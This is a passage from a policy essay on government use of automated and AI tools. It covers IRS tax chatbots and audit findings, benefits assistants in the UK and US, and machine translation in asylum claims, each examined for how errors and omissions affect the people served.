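Blank and Osofsky worried that personalised answers would make people trust the tool more, but the survey didn't find that the tool's users were more confident than people who read a publication. This is only weak evidence against the worry, because the respondents were judging someone else's taxes and had nothing at stake.

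### The proposed remedies

Blank and Osofsky want reasonable reliance on an automated tool to be a defence against penalties, unless the taxpayer entered false information. They would also let people hold the agency to statements that are the same for every user, as long as those statements don't conflict with the law. They wouldn't extend this to answers that depend on what the user types, partly because people could manipulate them. For example, someone could enter an equipment purchase, leave out that it has nothing to do with a business, and get a promise of a deduction.

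They also want agencies to publish the full decision tree behind each tool, including every question and possible answer. Outside experts could then look for mistakes, and users could see how different answers would have changed their result. Other proposals include warnings about unsettled law, a public archive of changes, and a written record that users can download.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, commissioned the research and adopted much of this advice in *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022). It recommended that agencies publish the questions and programmed responses, keep a searchable archive of updates, and give users a record with the date and time.

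ACUS was more cautious about penalties. It recommended only that agencies "consider" whether good-faith reliance should be a defence, and tell users prominently what they decide. It also recommended that an agency say prominently if it reserves the right to depart from its tool's answers. An agency could follow the whole recommendation and still penalise people who relied on its chatbot, as long as it had warned them.

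### Which users need relief?

In reply, Cauble questions the line between fixed statements and personalised answers. The Interactive Tax Assistant accepts only preset responses to preset questions, so the IRS can foresee every path through it and wrote every answer in advance. If anything, it is more reasonable for a user to rely on these answers because they look personal.

Cauble also considers whether the person used the tool before or after committing to the expense. Someone who enrols in an MBA because the tool called it deductible has made an expensive decision they might not otherwise have made. If they had already finished the degree and used the tool only to fill in a return, they owe the same tax they would have owed anyway. The first person has the stronger case, although the second may also suffer if they have spent the money and can't easily pay the tax.

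It also matters whether the user acts in good faith, which is often difficult to tell. The aspiring model may honestly believe that the answer about artificial teeth applies to cosmetic work, or may suspect that it doesn't and claim the deduction anyway. Cauble concludes that letting people pay less tax than the law requires is probably untenable, but finds it unsatisfying to leave honest users without a remedy.

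I think extra time to claim a refund is easiest to justify for people who overpaid. The law already entitled them to that money, so the treasury would lose only what it was never owed. But an extension is useless to someone who doesn't know about the mistake, so the agency would also have to announce its errors publicly.

The survey gives some support for publishing decision trees. In one scenario, a man with breathing difficulties takes his doctor's advice to leave his city because of wildfire smoke, but sees no doctor while away. Of the people who read the IRS publication, 77% thought he couldn't deduct the trip, compared with 53% of those who saw the tool. The publication warns that a doctor's recommendation isn't always enough. The tool shows the equivalent question only to people who give a particular answer to the previous one.

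A full decision tree would show everyone that question, but it would also show many people irrelevant details, which Cauble found can mislead them too.

### The debt collectors' chat tools

The IRS has a separate chatbot for people who owe tax or haven't filed a return. It belongs to the Automated Collection System, the part of the IRS that pursues these debts, so the same office helps people and collects from them. The chatbot gives preprogrammed replies, without generative AI, and can transfer users to a live chat with an employee.

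The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined both services in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (June 2026). Most of its figures are about the human live chat and come from statistical reports for February 2023 to December 2024.

TIGTA counted 635,684 live chats and classed 345,503 of them, or 54%, as unresolved:

| What happened | Chats |
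|---|---|
| The taxpayer left before reaching an employee | 136,838 |
| Someone left the chat or lost the connection | 127,288 |
| The employee told the taxpayer to phone | 81,377 |

Among chats that reached an employee, about 42% were unresolved. Neither figure is reliable, because employees sometimes recorded more than one outcome for a chat, or none, and recorded outcomes outnumber the chats in the system by 22,628. The IRS also counts a chat as resolved if the employee sends the taxpayer to another part of the agency, so some "resolved" problems may not have been solved.

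One record showed a single employee handling 603 chats at once. The IRS agreed that this was an error, since the system allowed only three. Its technical staff thought that employees may have left finished chats open, which distorted the calculation. But the auditors read transcripts for 40 employees and found that 24 had worked on several chats at the same time. Twelve of those employees had at least one chat open with a taxpayer whose identity they had verified, which increased the risk of sending private tax information to the wrong person. The auditors didn't pick the 40 at random, so we can't apply these proportions to all employees.

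TIGTA tested the chatbot in March 2025. It followed 206 paths through the menus and found 29 responses that needed improvement, for example because of broken links or missing instructions. The search box did much worse, failing to recognise or adequately answer 44 of 53 keywords or questions. Entering "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some terms produced computer code. The Spanish version had no search box.

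These defects are more basic than simplexity. Someone who gets computer code knows that the chatbot has failed and can look elsewhere, but the salesman has no reason to doubt his answer.

The IRS had no performance measures for either service, but made the live chat permanent in June 2025. After a session, the chatbot asked users whether it had helped, then thanked them with the words "We are collecting the information to help improve our service." Officials told the auditors that they didn't collect or review the replies.

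The IRS accepted all nine recommendations and said it had already carried out four. Some of its other promises are vague. For example, it plans to work with the supplier to find the cause of the faulty calculation and then "make a recommendation" about how to fix it.

### Generative AI

The IRS's plans for AI have changed several times. TIGTA reports that the IRS eliminated the office helping to develop its long-term AI strategy in March 2025 and put the strategy on hold. By October 2026, the agency's chief was promoting an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). The agency had cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025.

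The Government Accountability Office (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counted 126 AI projects at the IRS in June 2025, including eleven voice bots for the public and two chatbots. Together these bots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from just over 5 million the year before. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS now has hundreds of uses for AI and hasn't assessed the risks of some of them.

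The IRS's newest AI agent is for staff. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) describes a pilot in which the agent does "rote" work on returns the IRS has already flagged. Older machine-learning models pick out the unusual returns, and the agent then helps "build a case" for a person to decide, according to *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (Contestability, 2026). Taxpayers don't use this agent, so they can't correct it if it leaves out something in their favour.

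In Britain, GOV.UK Chat already uses generative AI to explain tax to the public, though HMRC doesn't run it.

A generative chatbot could reduce simplexity because it isn't limited to a fixed set of questions. It could ask the swimmer's parents whether the university can cancel the scholarship after an injury. But it has no decision tree to publish, and the agency can't check every answer in advance. Two people with the same problem might also get different advice, so a taxpayer would need a copy of their own conversation to prove what the chatbot told them. GOV.UK Chat keeps logs for only twelve months, while HMRC can generally reopen a tax bill for at least four years, so the official copy could be gone before a dispute begins.

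## Do benefits assistants help people claim everything they are entitled to?

A benefits assistant can answer a person's question correctly and still cost them money by not mentioning another benefit they could claim. Nobody has a good measure yet of how often this happens, because agencies mostly count answers and calls rather than the benefits people receive.

### Where the agency and the claimant part

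A benefits agency has to pay people what they are legally due, but it also wants to prevent fraud, save staff time and limit spending. The claimant wants the full amount soon, with no debt or penalty later.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for people with low incomes. It overpaid £9.5 billion across all benefits in 2024–25, or 3.3% of its benefit spending, according to Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*. Officials' mistakes left claimants underpaid by £1.2 billion, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary documents. The department has reviewed 1.15 million Universal Credit claims since August 2022 and puts the savings at £581 million, or about £505 a review. The overpayment and underpayment figures don't include people who never apply.

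Government offices can disagree about whether a benefits site should warn people who seem ineligible before they apply. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that about 46% of the 140,760 childcare applications made through the city's MyCity website came from people who weren't eligible. The auditors wanted the site to warn applicants whose income or child's age seemed to rule them out. The city's technology office objected that there are exceptions, such as for homeless families and children with special needs. A warning would save many people a wasted form, but it could put off some who qualify under an exception. A failed application takes a family an hour or so, while an unclaimed benefit could be worth thousands of dollars.

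Deciding what to tell the agency is harder, because saying too little can cost a claimant as much as saying too much. Carer's Allowance, a British benefit for people who look after someone disabled, stops entirely if the carer earns even slightly over a weekly limit. A 2025 review found 86,900 carers with debts caused by the benefits department's own failings, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with the Permanent Secretary* (2026). An assistant that warned carers about the limit in time would have helped both the carers and the department. But a claimant might be afraid to ask an assistant what happens if a boyfriend stays over a few nights a week, in case the question starts an investigation.

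Next, the claimant may have to describe a disability. For Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the extra costs of disability, the legal test is whether people can do a task safely, to an acceptable standard, as often as they need to and in a reasonable time. Someone who can cook one meal and then has to lie down might honestly answer yes to "Can you cook a simple meal?" and lose points. An independent adviser would explain the test first, but an agency may hesitate because the same explanation would help someone who wanted to exaggerate.

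The interests of the claimant and the agency conflict most directly when the agency refuses a claim, because every challenge takes up staff time and successful ones add to spending. British claimants normally have one month to ask the agency to reconsider.

### How an assistant can tilt the result without a false sentence

Suppose a woman has cut her working hours to look after her disabled mother. She asks an assistant whether she can get Universal Credit while working part-time. The assistant correctly replies that she can, and that her payment will fall as her earnings rise. It doesn't ask why she works part-time, so she never learns that carers can get an extra amount, worth roughly £200 a month.

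Later the department turns down part of her claim. She asks the assistant what the letter means, and it explains the reason but doesn't mention the one-month deadline. She doesn't phone anyone, so the agency records two questions answered and two calls avoided. Everything the assistant told her was true, but she could lose about £2,400 over a year.

This can happen without anyone intending it. An engineer might tell the model to keep answers short and on topic because users prefer that, and a manager might judge the project by how many calls the helpline gets.

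There is evidence that people lose money when human staff make this kind of omission. In 2018 the inspector general of the US Social Security Administration estimated that about 9,200 widows and widowers had missed out on roughly $130 million because staff hadn't told them they could take a survivor's benefit first and let their own pension grow until they were 70. For chatbots, there is good evidence that agencies count avoided calls as success, and some evidence that assistants fail to answer questions about benefits. The risk that they also leave out linked benefits or appeal deadlines is plausible but not yet shown, and there is no evidence that an agency has designed an assistant to leave them out.

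### The Open Data Institute's test

People can also ask a general chatbot, and some may prefer one that the agency doesn't run. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions about British public services. The study came from the Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London, and its partners.

The researchers had a language model write 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 pages of GOV.UK. Each question had an imaginary asker with an age, an income and a level of education, and the wording imitated real posts on forums such as Reddit. Seven models answered 7,355 of the questions, and four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500.

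A small language model then split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the reference answer from GOV.UK. The score combines two quantities:

- Precision is the share of the model's claims that the reference supports.
- Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1.

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Without example answers, the models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87. Their median scores were higher, at 0.86 to 0.96, which means most answers were good and a minority were very bad. The models rarely declined to answer for lack of knowledge, and none did so on more than 1.4% of the questions.

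In one example from the Open Data Institute, a model said that Guardian's Allowance was only for the guardian of a child who had died. The benefit is for people raising a child whose parents have died, so a family that believed the model would not apply. In another example, a model told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. She needed to hear about Scotland's own grant instead.

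The test is much less useful for finding omissions. Suppose the reference contains five facts. A model that gives exactly those five scores 1. If it adds two true claims about a linked benefit that the reference doesn't mention, precision falls to 5/7 and the score to 0.83, even though the answer is more helpful. The test can also miss an omitted deadline. Recall compares the number of supported claims with the number of facts in the reference, so a model that makes six supported claims gets full recall even if none of them is about the deadline.

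The scoring may have been lenient in practice, since Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average even though its answers contained about 17 more claims than the references did. The models date from 2025 or earlier and answered from memory, so current models, or an assistant like GOV.UK Chat that looks up official pages, would probably make fewer errors.

### Social Security's phone bot

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, has a conversational bot on its national phone line that answers 74 common questions. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, reports that automated services, including the bot, handled nearly 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 financial year, up from about 300,000 the year before. The agency said it had served 68 million callers in all, an increase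 of 65%.

About half of those callers dealt only with automation, and the agency knows little about how their calls went. It offers its survey only to callers who speak to an employee, and 87% of those who replied said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. Callers who get only automated service can leave comments on the agency's website. Between May and September 2025, another 3.8 million people hung up on the automated system before completing anything, about one for every seven callers served.

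Some of the growth may also be a counting error. Until April 2025 the agency counted automated responses rather than calls, so a call in which someone asked about a replacement card and then about the nearest office counted as two.

The Social Security Administration's main published figure for phone waits doesn't describe how long people waited. The published average was 15.9 minutes, while people who stayed on hold waited 59 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). Auditors did find the agency's published figures accurate, as the agency stressed in its press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025).

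The gap comes from how the agency counts callbacks. About 9.3 million callers stayed on hold, for an average of 59 minutes. Another 23.8 million accepted a callback, and the agency counts most of them as waiting zero minutes. Counting all of them as zero gives an average of about 17 minutes across both groups, close to the published figure. But callbacks took 109 minutes on average. Including that time, the average caller waited about 95 minutes to speak to someone.

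With waits like these, many people will settle for the bot. The bot is adequate for someone who wants to know when a payment will arrive. But a widow who asks about her own pension needs someone to point out that she could claim a survivor's benefit first, and a list of 74 answers may not prompt her to ask about it.

### Wanda and MyCity

New York State's WIC programme, which provides food for low-income mothers and young children, has a chatbot called Wanda. Nearly half of its users believed they were starting their application, according to *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* by Code for America, a non-profit that worked on the project. Code for America doesn't give the number of users or say how many went on to apply. But anyone who left thinking they had applied could have waited weeks for a decision on an application they had never submitted.

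The team tried adding a live chat with state employees, but it didn't help much. Local agencies run WIC, and the state employees couldn't see applicants' files, so they often had to refer people to the local office. Code for America and the state dropped the live chat and improved Wanda's self-service instead. This was reasonable given what those employees could do, but the live chat might have been much more useful if they had had access to the files.

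New York City's chatbot, which the city launched in 2023 to explain rules to business owners, had a worse record. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that reporters found the bot told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the bot would take.

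In March 2025 the city extended the bot to government services in general. The New York City Comptroller found that it then failed to answer questions about cash assistance that it should have answered, replying that it only covered New York City government topics. In one set of 48 questions that it should have answered, it gave no answer to 23 about government services, including five on childcare. When the auditors asked for a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old", they got no useful answer, but "5 year old kid" worked. They warned that this sensitivity to wording could particularly affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

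The bot's accuracy rates for August 2025 were between 84.8% and 92.7% when calculated from the number of questions asked. The city claimed that over 95% of answers were accurate, but it had divided by the number of exchanges recorded instead.

The auditors and the city had a similar disagreement about user ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback, while the city preferred to divide by all the answers, which gives about 2%. The auditors rightly objected that this counts everyone who didn't rate an answer as satisfied. But people who rate answers may be unusually annoyed, so 71% is probably too high for users as a whole.

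The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and listed it among his budget savings. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

### When the assistant works for a programme that can impose sanctions

In January 2026 the UK government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for job seekers that would do more than answer questions. Anthropic promised that it would give career advice, help people find training, and remember earlier conversations. Users would decide what the assistant remembers and could opt out at any time, and FutureScot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* describes the assistant as entirely optional. The government's first pilot of an AI agent since then helped people aged 16 to 24 explore careers and apply for jobs or training, according to Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app*. That source gives no results from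 the pilot.

A careers assistant for a school leaver has little power over its user. But many people on Universal Credit have to agree to commitments, such as spending a set number of hours looking for work. If they break one without a good reason, the department can sanction them by cutting their payments.

The DWP is building its own jobs and careers service, which will let it see how Universal Credit claimants "are meeting the commitments agreed with their Work Coach", according to *Building a Modern Employment Service* (2026), a government blog post. Work coaches are officials who help claimants find jobs and check that they are looking. In its *Work Hub privacy policy*, which covers CVs and job searches on its online service, the DWP writes, "We may use your information for any of our purposes." Neither document announces automatic sanctions. It's unclear whether the assistant built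 with Anthropic will share data with these services.

The possibility that a work coach will see the messages changes what a sensible claimant would type. Someone with a bad back might want to ask whether to give up on warehouse jobs. A good adviser needs to know about the back, but a work coach could take the same message as a refusal to look for available work. The claimant might then leave out the injury and get worse advice. Opting out may not solve this if the department comes to expect a digital record of job searches and treats its absence as a lack of effort.

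The record could also protect claimants. Someone accused of not looking for work could use it to show that they had sent forty applications, which is better evidence than a work coach's memory of a short meeting.

### What automated suspicion has cost claimants

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is also testing an AI tool for staff that picks out Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. An earlier model, also for staff, looks for fraud in requests for advance payments. According to a letter from the DWP to MPs, it identified about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff rejected, and directly saved less than £5 million in three years.

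Two older scandals, neither involving a chatbot, show how badly automated checks on benefit recipients can go wrong. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months and then lost their job appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had truthfully reported no income. The government demanded repayment unless people could prove they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips that were years old. It unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

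In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often demanded the whole benefit back over a small mistake, and its risk model gave higher risk scores to parents without Dutch nationality. Families lost their savings and homes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Better explanations wouldn't have fixed either scheme. For example, a Robodebt chatbot could have given people accurate instructions for repaying debts they didn't owe.

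### The agencies' case

Many people can't wait 95 minutes for an official. Code for America found that people often look up benefits on public transport, at the playground or between jobs, when a quick answer about which documents to bring could save them a trip. The organization also helped Maryland build a chatbot that told families whether they needed to apply for summer food money or would get it automatically.

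A generative assistant can also ask follow-up questions, which could help the woman caring for her mother as much as the parents of the swimmer with the scholarship. It could ask why she works part-time and then tell her about the extra amount for carers.

Software may also be more consistent than officials, who differ in knowledge and patience, because it can check every claimant for the same linked benefits, as Code for America recommends. Generative AI doesn't guarantee this consistency. The MyCity bot sometimes refused to answer a question, then answered it in detail when the auditors asked again.

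The effect on claimants also depends on how agencies use the savings. The UK government has estimated that moving contact away from phone, post and in-person services could save £4 billion (Gold, 2026, *Conversational AI is coming to government*). If agencies spend some of that on staff for appeals and complicated claims, people who never use the chatbot could benefit too. If they cut those staff instead, people with simple questions will get faster answers, but those with the most difficult claims will wait longer.

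An agency could test fairly cheaply whether mentioning linked benefits increases take-up. It could have its assistant mention them to a random half of users, then check its payment records six months later to see which half received more of what they were due.

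## Can machine translation carry an asylum seeker's words safely?

People claiming benefits can usually back up what they say with payslips or medical letters. Asylum seekers often have nothing but their own account, as Becker notes in *Deportation by Language* (2026). Officials therefore compare what the person told a border officer, wrote on a form and said at an interview, and may treat contradictions as a sign of lying. In the United States, a judge may disbelieve an applicant over an inconsistency that has little to do with why they fled.

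Machine translation can make applicants appear to contradict themselves. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking woman who told US interviewers that she had been alone during one event. Her written application seemed to place others with her, and a court denied her claim because of the mismatch. Uma Mirkhail, a translator who reviewed the papers, found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

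### One sentence on its way to the file

Suppose an Afghan woman says in Dari, "Asad-e 1400 ba khāna-e māmāyam raftam." This means "In Asad 1400 I went to my uncle's house."

Software first turns the speech into written Dari. Dari speakers usually leave out "I" and "we" because the verb ending shows who acted. *Raftam* ("I went") and *raftēm* ("we went") differ by only one vowel. The software picks whichever word better fits the sound and the rest of the sentence. It's more likely to pick the wrong one if the room is noisy, or if the speaker is crying or has an unfamiliar accent.

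A translation model then turns the text into English. Asad is a month in the Afghan calendar, from late July to late August, and also a man's name. The year 1400 began in March 2021, so the model has to convert the date. *Māmā* means a mother's brother, but looks like an English word for mother. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported errors of this kind from real cases in 2023, including names translated as months and incorrect time frames.

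The file might now read, "In August 2021 we went to my mother's house." Research cited in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) suggests that clumsy wording damages people's trust in a translation more than errors of meaning do, so an official who knows no Dari has little reason to question a sentence that reads this smoothly. Without a recording, no one can check the translation later either.

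At the asylum interview a year later, a human interpreter translates the same sentence correctly. The official now has two accounts, with different people and different houses, although the woman said the same thing both times.

Comparing versions of an applicant's story makes even a low rate of translation errors dangerous. Suppose an applicant tells a true story three times, and it contains thirty facts that matter. If each fact is translated correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all thirty are correct every time is only 16% (0.98^90). At 99.5% accuracy the chance is 64%, so more than a third of honest applicants would still have at least one error to explain.

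The same tool could make the same mistake all three times, and the versions would then match but all be wrong. A visible contradiction is more likely when a machine translates the form and a person interprets at the interview.

### Why small languages fare worse

A translation model learns largely from existing text, including sentences paired with their translations. English and French have a great deal of such text, from parliaments, books and websites. Pashto has much less, and Rohingya, which is mostly spoken, has very little. When a language has few examples, the model relies more on patterns learned from languages with more text.

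Dari is the variety of Persian spoken in Afghanistan, but most Persian text online comes from Iran. A model trained mainly on Iranian text may therefore mistranslate a military rank that a former Afghan soldier's claim depends on. For example, a colonel was a *dagarwal* in the Afghan army but is a *sarhang* in Iran's. Muhammed Yaseen, a translator with the volunteer network Respond Crisis Translation, told Rest of World that the tools he had tested failed on military ranks and on words for some relatives in Dari dialects.

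Speech recognition also needs recordings, which are even scarcer for many languages. Meta trained its latest speech model on more than 70 languages, according to *Meta Latest Lab With Real-Time Multilingual Transcription* (Stasimioti, 2026), but people speak roughly 7,000.

The complaints from Afghan translators are poor evidence about today's tools, because they date from 2023 or earlier and AI models have improved a great deal since then. Google Translate didn't recognise Dari in 2023, according to Futurism, but Google added it the following year.

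There seems to be no good public measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how well machines translate asylum testimony in Dari, Pashto, Tigrinya, Somali or Rohingya, and general translation scores are no substitute. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) goes further than most tests by measuring whether a translation lets people achieve a goal, but even this method doesn't capture cultural nuance, variation within a language or the needs of a particular institution. An agency's tool could score well on such a test, and the agency still wouldn't know whether it can understand a frightened asylum seeker from a remote area.

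### How solid are the documented cases?

Most of the known American cases come from Respond Crisis Translation, whose translators found the errors while helping people with their claims.

The pronoun case rests on Mirkhail's reading of the documents. It shows cause and effect most clearly, because the judge refused the claim over the same mismatch that Mirkhail traced to the tool. But Rest of World doesn't name the tool or cite a published judgment. The date is also uncertain, because Rest of World puts Mirkhail's discovery in 2020, while Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* mentions an Afghan claim rejected "in the past year", which may be a different case.

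Another case involves a Brazilian man, whom Context calls Carlos, who speaks Portuguese and can't read. In immigration detention in California, he filled in his asylum form by talking into a tablet connected to a translation app. His translator, Samara Zuza, said the form reached the court with the wrong city and state and with sentences reversed. She thinks these errors led officials to refuse his early requests for release. He got out in May 2020, after he and Zuza began working together. Zuza had seen the form, so her account of the errors is easy to believe, but her explanation for the refusals is a guess.

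In the third case, a woman fleeing domestic violence described abuse by "mi jefe", which some Spanish speakers use to mean "my father". According to Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, an AI tool translated it as "my boss" and officials initially denied her asylum. "Boss" is the ordinary meaning of *jefe*, so a human interpreter from another country might have made the same mistake. But a human could have noticed that the rest of her story took place at home and asked her whom she meant.

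Yaseen told Rest of World that he would expect at least 40% of asylum decisions to be wrong if people relied on machine translation for Afghan languages. A translator at Respond estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of his Afghan cases, according to Context. Neither the prediction nor the estimate comes from a published count.

We can't estimate how common such errors are from Respond's cases, because Respond has an interest in showing that human translators are needed, and people come to it when something has gone wrong. The errors could be rarer than Respond suggests, or more common, since someone deported after a mistranslation may never find a translator to review the file. The cases do show that small errors can reach the court and go unnoticed until someone who knows both languages checks.

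Browning (2026) warns that immigration lawyers can also damage their own clients' claims by relying on AI translations without checking them.

### Directions and testimony

Much of what officials say to migrants is logistical, such as telling them where to queue or asking whether anyone needs insulin. Machine translation suits this work because the need is immediate and mistakes are usually noticed. A man who walks to the wrong desk can be sent to the right one. Neither reason applies to testimony, since an interview can wait for an interpreter and an error may go unnoticed until the refusal letter.

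Agencies don't always separate routine conversations from those that could affect an asylum claim. An official told FedScoop that US border officers use Google Translate as well as CBP Translate to speak with people entering and leaving the country. Such a conversation may start with questions about luggage and move on to why the person came. If the tool translates "I need somewhere safe where I can work" as "I came to work", the mistranslated answer may come up again in an asylum hearing.

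Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports people, also has a real-time translation tool. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, at first decided that the tool didn't affect people's rights, partly because officers wouldn't rely on it alone for vital materials. Just Security pointed out that officers would probably use it to explain rights and deadlines anyway.

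In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security disclosed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). ICE developed the tool with Microsoft Azure, and the department now classes it as high-impact. For about a year, applicants' lawyers could not have learned from the public inventory that a machine might have translated their clients' words.

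In 2025, ICE dropped a five-week Spanish course for new officers in favour of translation technology, but it had still not bought the technology almost four months later, according to NBC News' *ICE has not yet purchased translation technology promised for new agents* (2025).

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which interviews many asylum applicants, has used machine translation in vetting. Officers had instructions to paste foreign-language social media posts into Google Translate and review the results, according to an agency manual quoted in an article from Princeton University. Applicants don't take part in this review, so they can't explain that a post was a joke or a line from a song.

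The preamble to the EU's AI Act gives the translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task, which can fall outside the act's rules for high-risk systems. That seems reasonable for a bus ticket but slightly odd for a letter in which an asylum seeker describes being tortured, and the initial documents may include either.

### Germany's accent test

Germany's asylum office uses software to estimate where applicants come from based on how they speak. An applicant without documents describes a picture in their native language over a special telephone. The software compares the recording with stored voices and reports the likely origin to an official as percentages, as Vallorani (2026) explains in *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence*.

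An accent reflects where someone learned to speak, which may not be their country of nationality. An Afghan who grew up as a refugee in Iran may sound Iranian. The stored recordings may also not include speakers from remote areas or minorities. Germany has disclosed the source of only one database, a Levantine Arabic one that it bought from the University of Pennsylvania.

German authorities have acknowledged a 15% margin of error for the software, which is only meant to support a decision. At that rate, most of the people it flags could be telling the truth. Suppose 1,000 people say they are Syrian and 950 of them are. If the software is wrong 15% of the time in each group, it will flag about 143 truthful people and 43 liars, so more than three-quarters of those flagged would be telling the truth. The real proportions depend on how many applicants lie and on the error rate for each dialect.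 A single overall figure can't show whether the errors fall mainly on people from small communities.

The test could also help people whom officials wrongly doubt, so it's more defensible as a reason to ask more questions about a person's home town than as evidence for refusing them.

### What if there is no good interpreter?

Many asylum seekers don't get a skilled interpreter who speaks their dialect, though critics of machine translation often compare it with one. A shortage of interpreters for Afghan languages slowed American cases after the Taliban took power in 2021. Dawson (2022) reports in *Lost in Translation at the Border* that speakers of Indigenous languages have waited in Mexico because nobody at the border could translate for them. Courts outside the asylum system also lack interpreters. Those of Cook County, which includes Chicago, have fewer than 30 who work full-time, according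 to *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (Austin, 2026).

Becker's figures from US immigration courts, for 2000 to mid-2025, suggest how badly the present system may serve speakers of small languages:

| Language | Share of asylum cases lost |
|---|---|
| Q'eqchi' | 87% |
| K'anjob'al | 86% |
| K'iche' | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% |
| All applicants | 58% |

Language may not explain the whole gap. Speakers of Mam, another Mayan language, lost only 50% of their cases, and Becker links this to the many Mam speakers whose cases are heard in San Francisco, where judges are unusually likely to grant asylum. But interpreting is clearly part of the problem. Some interpreters speak a different variant of the applicant's language, and judges have treated the resulting small mistranslations as a reason not to believe the applicant.

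Applicants may also have good reasons to distrust a human interpreter. In a small exile community, the interpreter may know the applicant's cousins or have ties to the government the applicant fled. A gay man might tell a machine something he wouldn't say in front of a man from his home town.

The supply of interpreters depends partly on what agencies will pay. ICE's deportation staff can reach interpreters for 135 languages through contracts, and spent $4.5 million on language services in the 2024 financial year, according to ICE (2025). That is less than a thousandth of the agency's budget. An advocate quoted in Fronteras Desk's *Asylum seekers must now provide their own interpreters. Advocates say that's impossible* argued that the country lacks funding for interpreters, not talent. This is convincing for Dari or Haitian Creole, but money would help less, at least quickly, with a Mayan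 language that has few speakers who know English.

Directly comparing human and machine translation would settle much of this, but no one seems to have done so for asylum interviews. Researchers could have several interpreters and several current models translate recordings of real interviews, then ask independent speakers of the same dialect to count the errors that would change a fact. The interpreters should include the relatives and hastily recruited volunteers whom applicants bring, as well as accredited professionals. A 2026 model could plausibly do better than some of the humans in Dari and much worse than all of them in Rohingya.

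Good interpreters stop the interview when they realise that the applicant hasn't understood. Even an accurate machine may not do this. The Lowy Institute argues that AI can't detect distress or hesitation. That is probably too strong a claim about current voice models, though it's unclear how reliably they detect distress across cultures.

Machine translation is easier to defend when it supplements human interpreters. In US immigration courts, interpreters translate only what the applicant says and what others say to the applicant, as Everett (2023) explains in *The Language of Record*. Applicants therefore can't follow the lawyers' arguments about them. Live machine captions could give them a rough idea of those arguments without replacing the interpreter.

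### Rules that would make it safer

The most important protection for testimony is a right to a competent human interpreter, paid for by the state. The UN refugee agency's handbook has long called for one. EU rules that took effect in June 2026 give applicants an interpreter at the interview when they need one, require an audio recording, and let applicants correct mistranslations in the written record.

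Since September 2023, people who apply to US Citizenship and Immigration Services for asylum have had to bring their own interpreter or risk delay or denial, according to Settle In's *Interpretation Requirements for Affirmative Asylum Applicants*. They therefore have to rely on relatives and charities, and Respond Crisis Translation reports that scammers charge migrants "obscene fees" for fake interpreters.

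Immigration courts still have to give people a fair hearing. But in February 2025 the government rescinded a 2023 memo that told judges how to provide interpretation, according to the law firm Miller Mayer. Nepyork's *Trump Administration Revokes 2023 Memo on Language Access in Immigration Courts* notes that the memo also stressed that the interpreter and the applicant should fully understand each other before testimony began. Checking this takes a few minutes and would catch many interpreters who speak the wrong variant of a language.

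Officials should read the written record back to the applicant in their own language, but a machine shouldn't do this with its own translation. If a tool wrongly translates "mi jefe" as "my boss", it can turn "my boss" back into "mi jefe" when the record is read back. The woman then hears her own words and confirms a record that is wrong. A person who understands both versions would have a much better chance of catching the error. Any correction also has to reach the decision-maker. In Britain, applicants can correct the interview record but never see the AI summary that the decision-maker reads, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026).

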